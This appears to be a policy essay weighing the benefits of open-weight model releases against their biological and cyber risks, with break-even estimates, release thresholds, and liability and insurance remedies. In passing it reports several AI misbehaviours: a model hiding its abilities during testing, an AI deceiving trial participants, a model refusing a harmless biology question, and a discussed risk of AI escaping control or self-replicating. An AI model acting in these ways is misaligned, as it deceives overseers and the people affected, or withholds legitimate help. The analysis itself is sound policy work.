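The open alternative to paid access depends heavily on China. 观察者网 reports that 89% of what American businesses spend on open models goes to Chinese ones, including 61% to Moonshot's Kimi alone. Moonshot can't take back the models it has published, so it has less power over its users than a closed supplier would, though they still depend on it for the next version.

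Cheaper closed services would not provide this benefit, and might reduce it by drawing more customers to the same few companies. Rules that force closed developers to serve everyone on equal terms would help, but a company or government could still switch the model off.

### Research that needs the weights

Researchers need a model's weights, or something close to them, to examine the calculations inside it, to see how changing those calculations affects its behaviour, and to test whether its safeguards survive an attacker's retraining. Published weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Researchers can still study much of a model's behaviour without its weights, including how often it refuses requests and how much it helps beginners. The laboratory trial of novices, for example, used only closed models.

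Outside safety research is a strong reason to publish some models, but a weaker reason to publish the largest, because these researchers seem to work mostly with smaller ones. In 2025, people in the field looked for safety studies using DeepSeek's full-size V3 and R1 and found very few, though researchers often used models with 8 billion to 70 billion weights. Cost is one likely reason, since an academic group may not have $200,000 for chips. If most research uses small models, a developer can provide much of the benefit by publishing those, which are also less useful to attackers.

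Results from small models, such as those on data filtering, may not hold for large ones, and research on large models should become easier as the tools improve. But researchers can already download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so another model of the same size adds little to this research unless it behaves in a new way.

A closed developer could instead let approved researchers examine and retrain a large model on the developer's own machines. This would still allow most of these experiments without giving everyone the weights. But the developer would choose the researchers, and might turn away its critics or end a study whose results it disliked. Letting an independent body choose the researchers would remove much of this problem. Few developers offer such deep access, so for now published weights are often the only option.

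### The refused biologists

Filters that stop dangerous biology requests also stop harmless ones. In a small comparison from September 2026, Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked six models how a laboratory method removes a patient's own DNA from a clinical sample, which makes microbes easier to detect (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered.

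Quick graded the answers, giving Opus 5 a score of 75% and the open-weight models between 60% and 85%. Each answer cost $2.15 with Opus 5 and $0.04 to $0.99 with the open-weight models.

The comparison covers one question, nine runs and one grader, who also wrote the question. DeepSeek's score rose from 60% to 85% on a higher effort setting, so the ranking of the models means little. One refusal also can't show how often biologists meet this problem. Constantinides reports several others. In one, the model refused to explain a basic genetics term in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses, which suggests that the filters are inconsistent as well as strict.

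Constantinides and Quick reached the open-weight models through OpenRouter, a paid service. The lack of a strict filter helped them, and they didn't need the weights for that. Anthropic could give biologists the same help by making its filter more accurate, or by relaxing it for biologists whose identity it has checked.

Vetted access of this kind would work best for people at well-known institutions. A scientist at a small company, or in a country the developer considers risky, might wait months for approval or never get it. Open release helps these people because nobody has to approve them, but it helps attackers for the same reason. Being refused access does little harm when another model can answer the question, as happened here. It would do much more harm if the best closed model could solve a problem that no open model could.

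### How much is this worth in a year?

Only the saving on price has a usable estimate. 观察者网, citing Menlo Ventures, reports that people used about 2,900 trillion tokens a month from open models in September 2026, at an average price of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. At that rate, buying the same number of tokens at the closed-model price would cost about $20 billion more a year.

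This is close to an upper limit, since many users would have bought less at the higher price or found a cheap closed model. Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation allows for cheap closed models. Users spent about $4.5 billion a year on open models at the September rate. If that was 4% of all spending on models, the total was about $113 billion, and an extra 1.0% to 3.5% would be $1.1 billion to $4 billion. The percentages are from 2025 and may no longer hold, because open models are now much more widely used.

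Companies that sell closed models lose part of whatever users save. Suppose users would have bought only half of those tokens at $0.70, and that open and closed models cost the same to run. On that half, users save about $10 billion a year and the sellers lose the same amount. Users would not have bought the other half at the higher price. If the value of these tokens to users is spread evenly between the two prices, they are worth about $5 billion more than users paid. Users therefore gain about $15 billion, but the public as a whole, including the sellers, gains only about $5 billion.

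The evidence therefore suggests that open-weight models together save users roughly $1 billion to $20 billion a year. The lower half seems more likely, and the saving could be below $1 billion if developers would have sold the same models just as cheaply as a service. Privacy, adaptation, permanence, competition and research could add billions more, but nobody has measured them. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found little direct evidence of economic benefit and relied on comparisons with open-source software. Open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, according to a projection in one study, but AI models are too different from ordinary software for that percentage to apply to them.

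Even the extent of open-model use is uncertain. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Menlo Ventures puts open models at 19% of business usage, but that they handled 56% of tokens in August on a service run by the software company Vercel. Neither figure includes models that people run privately.

A single release is worth much less than the total. If Moonshot's share of the benefit matches its 61% share of spending, all its models together are worth about $0.6 billion to $12 billion a year to users. If Moonshot had withheld one model, most of that model's users could have switched to an earlier Kimi or a rival's open model, and would have lost only the difference in value between the withheld model and its replacement.

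## At what capability does release become net harmful?

OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers have set capability thresholds at which they promise stricter safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies, according to Anterola and colleagues, who think the companies set them ad hoc and with little justification. The main thresholds leave out the benefits of a release, so they can't show when it does more harm than good. But they affect real decisions, and an estimate of harms and benefits can show whether they are set at roughly the right level.

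### The thresholds in use

The biological levels of three large developers, as of April 2026, were:

| Developer | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical threats | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making weapons that could be catastrophic | CB-2: significant help for groups such as expert teams in causing damage far beyond COVID-19 |
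| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model can reach Critical by building working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind has a single cyber level. Anthropic has none, because it dropped the category in February 2026 without ever deciding where to set the threshold.

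This gap had an effect by April 2026, when OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards, including a vetted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the same month, took over AISI's 32-step network in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic chose to restrict it anyway.

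The lower biological levels look similar but use different comparisons. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a model can be High even if it adds nothing to what people can already download. That may be sensible for deciding when to guard a paid service, but it doesn't measure what a new release would change. Google DeepMind's levels depend on expected harm rather than capability, so a model could meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Meta also starts from the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent.

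It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one of these lines. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met that threshold. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed CB-1. It also conceded that CB-2, taken literally, would cover "many models already". Anthropic doesn't read it that way and said it would probably revise the text.

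The open-weight framework Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, should restrict or stage release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend release of a red-zone model until the developer has re-evaluated it. A model enters the red zone by crossing a red line, which represents an unacceptable outcome in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats. Yellow lines give earlier warning.

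These lines come from a general framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The laboratory tested leading models against an earlier version of the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks. The testers could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biology.

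Other Chinese developers are adopting similar rules. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that around the start of December DeepSeek published a risk policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

### Why open release needs a lower threshold

When a closed model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can add filters and account checks and keep selling access. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company accepts up to $1 billion a year of expected harm from a model, and its safeguards prevent 98% of the harm. It could then sell access to a model that would do up to $50 billion of harm a year without safeguards. If the company published the weights, attackers could remove the safeguards, so the same limit would rule out any model that would do more than $1 billion of harm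 a year without them.

Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion without numbers. They advise developers to set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because attackers of every kind get access and some can train the model further. They say the right threshold depends on how well a society can withstand attacks, so better defences could raise it. They leave the final judgement to the developer, so two developers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

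Anterola and colleagues do attach numbers to the form of release. They estimate the cyber harm that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add each year:

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a paid service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.3 billion |
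| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues assume that open weights cause twice as much harm as a paid service. They compare their results with $1 billion, the amount of damage at which California and New York law treats an incident as catastrophic. To get below that figure, a paid service would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them.

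But $1 billion a year is a poor limit for deciding on releases. The laws apply that figure to single incidents, while the table's figures are yearly totals of mostly small ones. By the same method, a public AI service whose model can't complete the network still adds an estimated $49.9 billion of harm a year, because most of the estimated harm comes from ordinary fraud and malware. A $1 billion limit would rule out nearly every public AI service, however useful. To find the capability level at which release becomes net harmful, we have to compare the harm with the benefit.

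### Greenblatt's estimate for biology

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed models have good safeguards. Anthropic had just released Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model had this level of ability.

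Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt thought open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.1% × 30 million), less than a third of the stated total of 100,000. To reach that total with pandemics of that size, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points.

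The estimate can also reach 100,000 if some pandemics are much worse than COVID-19. Suppose the yearly chance of a pandemic rises by 0.2 percentage points, and nine in ten of the extra pandemics kill 30 million people while the tenth kills 230 million. The extra pandemics then kill 50 million people on average, and the expected toll is 100,000 a year. Greenblatt expects a heavy tail of this kind, partly because one well-publicised attack might inspire others. So the estimate is consistent, but much of it may depend on disasters worse than any recent pandemic.

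Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To match that, open release would have to add about 0.1% to 1% more to the world economy than the same models would add as paid services. Greenblatt doubts that it would, and the savings to users from all open-weight models, roughly $1 billion to $20 billion a year, support that doubt. Even 30,000 deaths a year would cost $30 billion to $300 billion, which is more than those savings.

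Greenblatt gives little evidence for the probability, which depends heavily on how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack. He says relevant experts have similar estimates. A reader replied that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, or about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. Another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4%. This comparison makes the estimate easier to picture, but natural epidemics don't show how often people would cause one deliberately.

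### The argument from AI takeover

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing such models is probably good on balance. Greenblatt's main worry is that much more powerful AI systems could escape human control and take over. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to prevent this and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at about 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

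With 8.2 billion people alive, 20% is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open release caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years, it would save as many people as it killed by reducing those expected deaths by about 0.03%. So someone who shares Greenblatt's view of the danger needs to believe only that open models reduce it slightly to favor release. But if open models increased the danger by the same amount, release would cause twice as many deaths, and nobody can measure effects that small. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models might also increase the danger by helping outsiders build more capable AI.

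Greenblatt does not recommend release. He calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and says a company that published such a model without approval from an impartial and legitimate body would be acting aggressively. He advises people worried about takeover not to campaign for or against such releases, but to press companies to keep their safety promises and test their models properly.

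Critics questioned the benefit to research because safety researchers mostly use smaller models, which developers could release with less danger. Greenblatt replied that research on large models might grow, but agreed that the effect was uncertain and that further open releases might make little difference. According to the essay, the benefit would also be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

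Another critic worried that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, so that the developer would publish it and it could spread beyond anyone's control. The release would then cause the disaster it was meant to help prevent. Another objection is that those who died would be people who never agreed to the tradeoff. Greenblatt's call for an impartial body to make the decision only partly answers this objection.

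Even Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful once models can make AI research progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Release probably also becomes harmful once models can greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, though this is less certain.

The limit on AI research may be close. Anterola and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's models improved about 2.7 times as fast between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview as they had in an earlier period. That calculation measures general ability and doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. If AI did cause much of it, the best closed models were already near the limit in April 2026. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within months.

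### The break-even probability

Without the takeover argument, the decision depends on a probability that we can calculate. A release breaks even when its yearly benefit equals the added yearly chance of a pandemic times the cost of that pandemic. The cost is the number of deaths times the value of each life, so:

*break-even probability = yearly benefit ÷ (deaths × value per life)*

If open release brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, and a pandemic would kill 30 million people whose lives are valued at $5 million each, the pandemic would cost $150 trillion. Release would then do more harm than good if it added more than about 0.033 percentage points, or one in 3,000, to the annual probability of such a pandemic.

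The benefit of $50 billion is generous, at more than twice the highest estimate of what users save, which allows for privacy, research and other benefits that nobody has measured. The table changes one input at a time. Its last column gives the yearly result if release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a pandemic, the low end of Greenblatt's range.

| Change from the starting case | Break-even probability | Net result at 0.1 points |
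|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033% (1 in 3,000) | −$100 billion |
| Benefit of $5 billion | 0.0033% (1 in 30,000) | −$145 billion |
| Benefit of $200 billion | 0.13% (1 in 750) | +$50 billion |
| 1 million deaths | 1% (1 in 100) | +$45 billion |
| 300 million deaths | 0.0033% (1 in 30,000) | −$1,450 billion |
| $1 million per life | 0.17% (1 in 600) | +$20 billion |
| $10 million per life | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) | −$250 billion |

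The result reverses if the benefit is much larger, the pandemic is much smaller, or each life is given a low value. If the added chance is 0.33 points instead of 0.1, only the much smaller pandemic reverses it.

For the benefit to reach $200 billion, most of it would have to come from something nobody has put a dollar value on, most likely preventing a few companies from controlling AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to an October 2026 Newsroom America article. Someone who values it very highly can reasonably accept more biological risk. But they should count only the part of the benefit that depends on publishing the most dangerous models, since safer open models also limit the power of the largest companies.

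The size of the pandemic matters more than any other input in the table, and the right figure is the average death toll rather than the typical one. If nine in ten engineered outbreaks killed a million people and the tenth killed 300 million, the average would be about 31 million. The break-even probability would then stay near one in 3,000, even though most outbreaks would be far smaller than COVID-19.

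The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study provide a rough check. When they imagined models that helped novices a great deal, they raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak by 0.4 percentage points, counting only outbreaks that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. If open models caused the whole increase, release would be net harmful when the average outbreak killed more than 2.5 million people. If they caused a quarter of it, the threshold would be 10 million. The forecasters weren't asked for an average death toll, so their estimates don't settle whether release would be net harmful.

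Safeguards can also change the result. Greenblatt guesses that filtering dangerous virology out of the training data, or making the model unlearn it, could cut the risk to a half or a third of its original level. Cutting a risk of 0.1 points to a third leaves 0.033 points, which is the break-even probability in the starting case. Greenblatt also thinks that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, but not once models can help develop new weapons.

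The calculation so far assumes that the benefit and the danger last equally long, but the danger may last longer because developers can't recall published weights. If developers later publish better models with the dangerous knowledge filtered out, users will switch to them, but an attacker can keep the old one. If the old model brings $50 billion of benefit in a single year and adds to the danger for five years, the break-even probability falls to 0.0067% a year, or one in 15,000.

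### How capable is too capable?

A developer can't test directly whether a model adds one in 3,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic. If ten people attempt an attack each year, the model would add that much by raising each person's chance of success by just one in 30,000. A trial would need about 90,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one extra success.

Developers therefore use testable thresholds, such as a doubling of some score. Anthropic ran trials in which people with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance. A better score on a protocol also does not necessarily mean a better chance of making a weapon.

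Suppose, though, that a developer could measure by what factor a model multiplies the risk, counting extra attempts as well as extra successes. The factor at which release breaks even then depends on how large the yearly risk already is:

| Yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic without the release | Increase at which release breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 34 times |
| 0.01% | 4.3 times |
| 0.033% | 2 times |
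| 0.1% | 1.3 times |

A doubling is the right threshold only if the present risk is about 0.033% a year. If the risk is 0.1%, a model that raises it by a third is already too dangerous to release. If it is 0.001%, releasing a model that raises it tenfold would still do more good than harm. Estimates of the present risk span a wider range than the table does. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, though they also covered accidents and much smaller outbreaks. Better tests of models won't settle the biological threshold unless estimates of the present risk also improve.

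Anterola and colleagues tried to set a minimum threshold for biological risk that every company could share, and concluded that nobody can do so yet. No existing test meets all three of their criteria: covering the whole process of making a weapon, having support from several independent groups, and leaving room for models to score higher. They propose a rule to use once the evidence exists. Specialists would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, giving ranges to show their uncertainty, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates. A model would reach the threshold if the 90th percentile of the simulated results showed something like a doubling of the overall chance of success.

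The rule would count only help with the hardest stages, most of which involve physical work. Models already do so well on questions about information that further gains may not change an attacker's overall chance of success. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to use the common threshold for novices mainly to decide whether they need more assessment or safeguards, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials.

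### Break-even for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are frequent enough to count, so the calculation can use a number of incidents instead of a probability:

*break-even number of extra incidents = yearly benefit ÷ average loss per incident*

Anterola and colleagues give rough figures for successful attacks and the losses they cause. They chose these figures so that the losses add up to $500 billion, a central estimate of yearly losses worldwide, so the individual rows are only illustrative. The last two columns show how many more successful attacks would cancel a benefit of $10 billion or $50 billion if all the harm came from one kind of attack.

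| Kind of attack | Loss per success | Successes a year now | Extra to cancel $10 billion | Extra to cancel $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords and accounts | $10,000 | 8 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| Ransomware in smaller firms | $550,000 | 100,000 | 18,000 | 91,000 |
| Ransomware in large firms | $4 million | 25,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Break-in through a software supplier | $500 million | 70 | 20 | 100 |
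| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $3 billion | 6 | 3 to 4 | 17 |

Four additional successful attacks on power or water systems would be enough to outweigh a $10 billion benefit, while a model that helps only with petty fraud would have to cause an enormous number of extra thefts to do the same. A cyber threshold should therefore depend mainly on abilities that matter in the costliest attacks, even if models more often help with less damaging ones.

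The $10 billion is 2% of the estimated $500 billion in yearly worldwide losses, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. A release could cause more harm than good without anyone seeing the difference in the worldwide total. Insurance claims or counts of ransomware victims would be more sensitive measures.

Anterola and colleagues' model can also be used to estimate the harm a single release adds. Of the $67.9 billion in yearly harm from a public service at the level of Mythos Preview, $18 billion comes from attacks on large firms, which depend on being able to take over a network. In their model, nearly all of the rest also occurs with weaker AI models, which are already public. Doubling the $18 billion for open weights gives $36 billion of added harm a year, if no equally capable model is available. The table compares this with an invented benefit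 of $10 billion from the release.

| Change from the starting case | Added harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36 billion | −$26 billion |
| Existing attackers also succeed more often | $96 billion | −$86 billion |
| The developer would otherwise sell a filtered service | $26 billion | −$16 billion |
| Defenders use the model to prevent half the harm | $18 billion | −$8 billion |
| Defenders prevent three quarters of the harm | $9 billion | +$1 billion |
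| Worldwide losses are $100 billion, not $500 billion | $7 billion | +$3 billion |
| The benefit is $40 billion | $36 billion | +$4 billion |

The second row corrects an omission by Anterola and colleagues, who count the new attacks that a model makes possible but not the higher success rate of attacks that would have happened anyway. They assume that 60% of AI-assisted attacks on large firms succeed, compared with 50% of unassisted ones. If existing attackers also gained those ten percentage points, the harm would be much greater. But the 60% figure comes from a simulated network without defenders, so it is probably too high for real firms.

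The two inputs that most deserve better evidence are the harm that defenders prevent and the harm that attackers could do with other models.

### Separate thresholds for biology and cyber

In cybersecurity, the capability level at which release becomes net harmful changes as other models improve and software developers fix flaws. The threshold should therefore depend on how far a model exceeds existing open-weight models at the most damaging kinds of attack, and on how much defenders have already used it. A developer whose model is over the threshold can delay release until it no longer is.

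Anterola and colleagues propose a fixed minimum level of cyber capability that would trigger stricter safeguards. A model would reach it by completing AISI's 32-step network in an attempt that uses no more than 100 million tokens. They require the lower end of a statistical confidence range for the model's success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the method they chose, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%, which meets the requirement.

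Their minimum is a reasonable signal for closer examination, but they don't intend it as a rule for releases. It would be a poor rule because it would treat the tenth model to complete the network the same as the first, even though the tenth might add almost nothing.

For biological risks, release decisions need a fixed capability threshold as well as a comparison with other models. Most of the defences that would make releasing a dangerous model safer take years to build, so waiting a few months achieves much less in biology. An attacker also needs to succeed only once. And if each release were judged only against other models, a series of small improvements could take open-weight models past the level at which they give amateurs serious help.

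Tse and colleagues recommend the most thorough testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This advice fits cybersecurity better than biology. As closed models improve, an open-weight model can be well below the frontier and still be more dangerous in biology than any model that was public a year earlier. Tse and colleagues' red lines could prevent this, provided that developers don't raise them as the frontier advances.

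Based on the figures above, a sensible biological threshold would be close to the lower level that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, which is meaningful help for people with basic technical training. A closed model can exceed that level if its safeguards work. An open-weight model should stay below it unless its developer has good evidence that the added yearly risk is less than about one in 3,000, or less than one in 30,000 if the release is worth only $5 billion a year.

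### Where current models stand

The best open-weight models already seem to fit OpenAI's description of High capability in cybersecurity. Researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn public fixes into working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox, which seems to amount to automating the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. There is no comparable evidence for Critical capability, since the same researchers failed to break into Chrome with GLM-5.3.

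Of the recent releases, GLM-5.3 is the most likely to have done more harm than good, because it was well ahead of other open-weight models at building exploits when Z.ai published it in August 2026. If its benefit was a few billion dollars, the release had a net cost in most rows of the last table. But defenders had already had nearly five months to repair software using Mythos Preview, a somewhat stronger model. If that work prevented most of the added harm, the release may have done slightly more good than harm. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks this autumn, but this doesn't settle the question because nobody has published the losses.

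The effect of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to judge. The release may have added a lot to what open-weight models could do to take over protected networks, since no other open-weight model matched it there. But it may have added nothing on Moonshot's own test of exploiting known flaws, where a rival already scored higher.

Developers as cautious as OpenAI would probably treat the leading open-weight models as High in biology. GPT-5 scored about 41% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Anterola and colleagues, when OpenAI decided to treat it as High. GLM-5.2 has since scored 56.4% on a text-only set of virology questions. The two question sets differ, and OpenAI also considered other evidence, but human experts scored only a little over 20% on each set.

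Test scores alone don't show that these models exceed the break-even probability. In the one large laboratory trial, mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most, and nobody has run a comparable trial with 2026 open-weight models. Greenblatt's range of 0.1 to 0.33 points would be three to ten times the break-even figure in the starting case, but it covers all open models that significantly help amateurs combined, and it isn't clear that today's models do. If they do, withholding one more model of equal ability would reduce the danger very little.

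The next large step in biology would be an open-weight model that matches the closed model Anthropic assessed in September 2026 as a meaningful help to people with basic technical training. Releasing such a model would cross the biological threshold proposed here. Open-weight models are only about three months behind closed ones in general ability, so in 2027 or sooner a developer could have to decide whether to release one this capable.

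## Why might a developer release a harmful model, and what would change that?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model has reason to count only its own gains and losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn the developer a profit of $500 million, save its users $2 billion and do $4 billion of damage to other people. Suppose also that the developer expects to pay only $20 million in compensation, because few victims can trace an attack to its model. It would come out $480 million ahead, although everyone together would be $1.5 billion worse off. If $300 million of the profit came from customers who would otherwise have paid its rivals, the overall loss would be $1.8 billion.

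A developer that gives away its weights can sell products built around them, and it can also gain from its customers' dependence on it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese developers' pursuit of this dependence to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications. Developers behind the leaders may gain the most, because few people will pay full price for the second-best closed model, but a free one can attract users and force the leaders to cut their prices.

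The gap between the public's expected loss and the developer's is widest for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion publishes a model that adds one in 3,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic costing $150 trillion. The public's expected loss is $50 billion a year. Even if a court would make the developer pay everything it had, its own expected loss is about $7 million a year.

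Developers have some selfish reasons to be careful. Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major terrorist attack involving AI could lead to heavy-handed rules, including limits on distributing models. But those rules would apply to every developer, so the one whose model was used in the attack would bear only part of the burden.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers that cared only about the public good would publish harmful models too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the person with the most favourable view of it decides for the whole group. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them, but it took only one landowner, in 1859, who thought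 a few rabbits could do little harm.

To apply their mathematical model to a release, suppose that publishing an AI model would have a value of −1 to the public. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes if its estimate is above zero, which happens about 16% of the time. If *N* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84*ᴺ*, which is 29% for two developers, 50% for four and 82% for ten.

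Developers can reduce the problem by requiring a higher estimate of a release's value before they publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold for four developers is about 1, if the true values of possible releases vary around zero as much as the errors in the estimates do. The table applies their model to four developers and adds two cases, one where developers count their own profit and one where a single developer isn't cautious.

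| How the four developers decide | Chance that someone publishes a harmful model (value −1) | Chance that someone publishes a beneficial model (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes if its estimate is above 0 | 50% | Over 99% |
| Each adds 0.5 to its estimate for its own profit | 77% | Over 99% |
| Each publishes only if its estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| Three require an estimate above 1, and one above 0 | 21% | 98% |

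If all four developers are cautious, the public loses few good releases, because any of the four can still publish. But if one developer keeps the lower threshold, the chance of a harmful release more than doubles.

Developers don't judge the risks of release independently, because they read the same studies and run similar tests. This makes it less likely that one of them will be far more optimistic than the rest, but more likely that they will all make the same mistake. A release by one overly optimistic developer also matters most when the model is the first at a new level of capability, since a second model of equal ability adds much less harm.

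### Making developers pay for near misses

The standard economic remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes it pay for it. Weil (2024), a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts should do this by holding AI developers strictly liable, so that they pay for harm their models cause even if they were not careless. This would give developers a reason to look for new safety measures instead of only following established ones.

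Ordinary compensation doesn't work for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when their systems cause smaller harms. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court awards them $10 million in total compensation. It also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. So it adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

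Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections. American courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that reveal a risk of catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of that risk would vary widely. The signal to developers would be so unclear that they might spend money on better lawyers instead of safety. Weil acknowledges the legal obstacles but thinks legislatures could remove them. Weil also replies that every policy for reducing risk depends on an estimate of it, and a jury at least knows how a particular system failed.

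The scarcity of near misses is a more serious problem for open-weight models. If only one in ten developers that took the risk in Weil's example ever faced a near-miss case, each would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion to compensate, and few developers could pay that. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method fails where near misses are unlikely. That may well be true of biological weapons, since sophisticated attacks are so rare. Smaller cyberattacks are common, but victims can seldom prove which model an attacker ran in private.

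Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model Meta had published. But a court could not hold Meta responsible if the release pushed a competitor to rush out something dangerous. Weil therefore accepts that open release may need some direct regulation.

Liability has even less effect on developers in China. An American court can rule against Moonshot or Z.ai, but the plaintiff may be unable to collect damages if the company has few assets in the United States. A treaty could require each country to enforce the other's judgments, though Weil doubts that one is feasible.

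### Insurance before release

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor set aside enough money to cover the risk itself would not be allowed to release the model. Insurers, who would be more cautious than the developer, would then assess the risk, and the developer would have to pay before anything went wrong.

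The US government has for years required insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes how this might work, with experts writing detailed scenarios and underwriters then quantifying them. These estimates would still depend on guesses about rare events, but an insurer loses money if it guesses too low.

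An open release is hard to insure. A car insurer can raise the premium or cancel the policy when a driver becomes more dangerous, but a published model stays available after the policy ends. The insurer would have to charge upfront for the risk of misuse in every later year. Few insurers would offer such a policy at any price, so compulsory insurance might amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models.

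Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee based on its risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts and the developers themselves. Respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than others had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. Developers would know their fee and which risks they could reduce to lower it.

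Trout's fee applies to each training run, so it would affect the decision to release a model only if there were a separate charge for publication. If a released model created a one in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic costing $150 trillion, that risk would justify a charge of $1.5 billion for each year the model remained a threat. The US government could collect this from Meta or Amazon, but not from a Chinese developer without business in the United States. An American developer charged that much would also lose users to Chinese rivals.

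### Review and tiered release

A government can also require developers to get permission before they publish. An outside reviewer has less reason than the developer to ignore harm to strangers. If one body decides for all developers, review also removes the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer can no longer release a model alone. But giving several bodies a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of four reviewers could block a release, and their errors were the same size as the developers' in the table, they would stop half of the beneficial releases worth +1.

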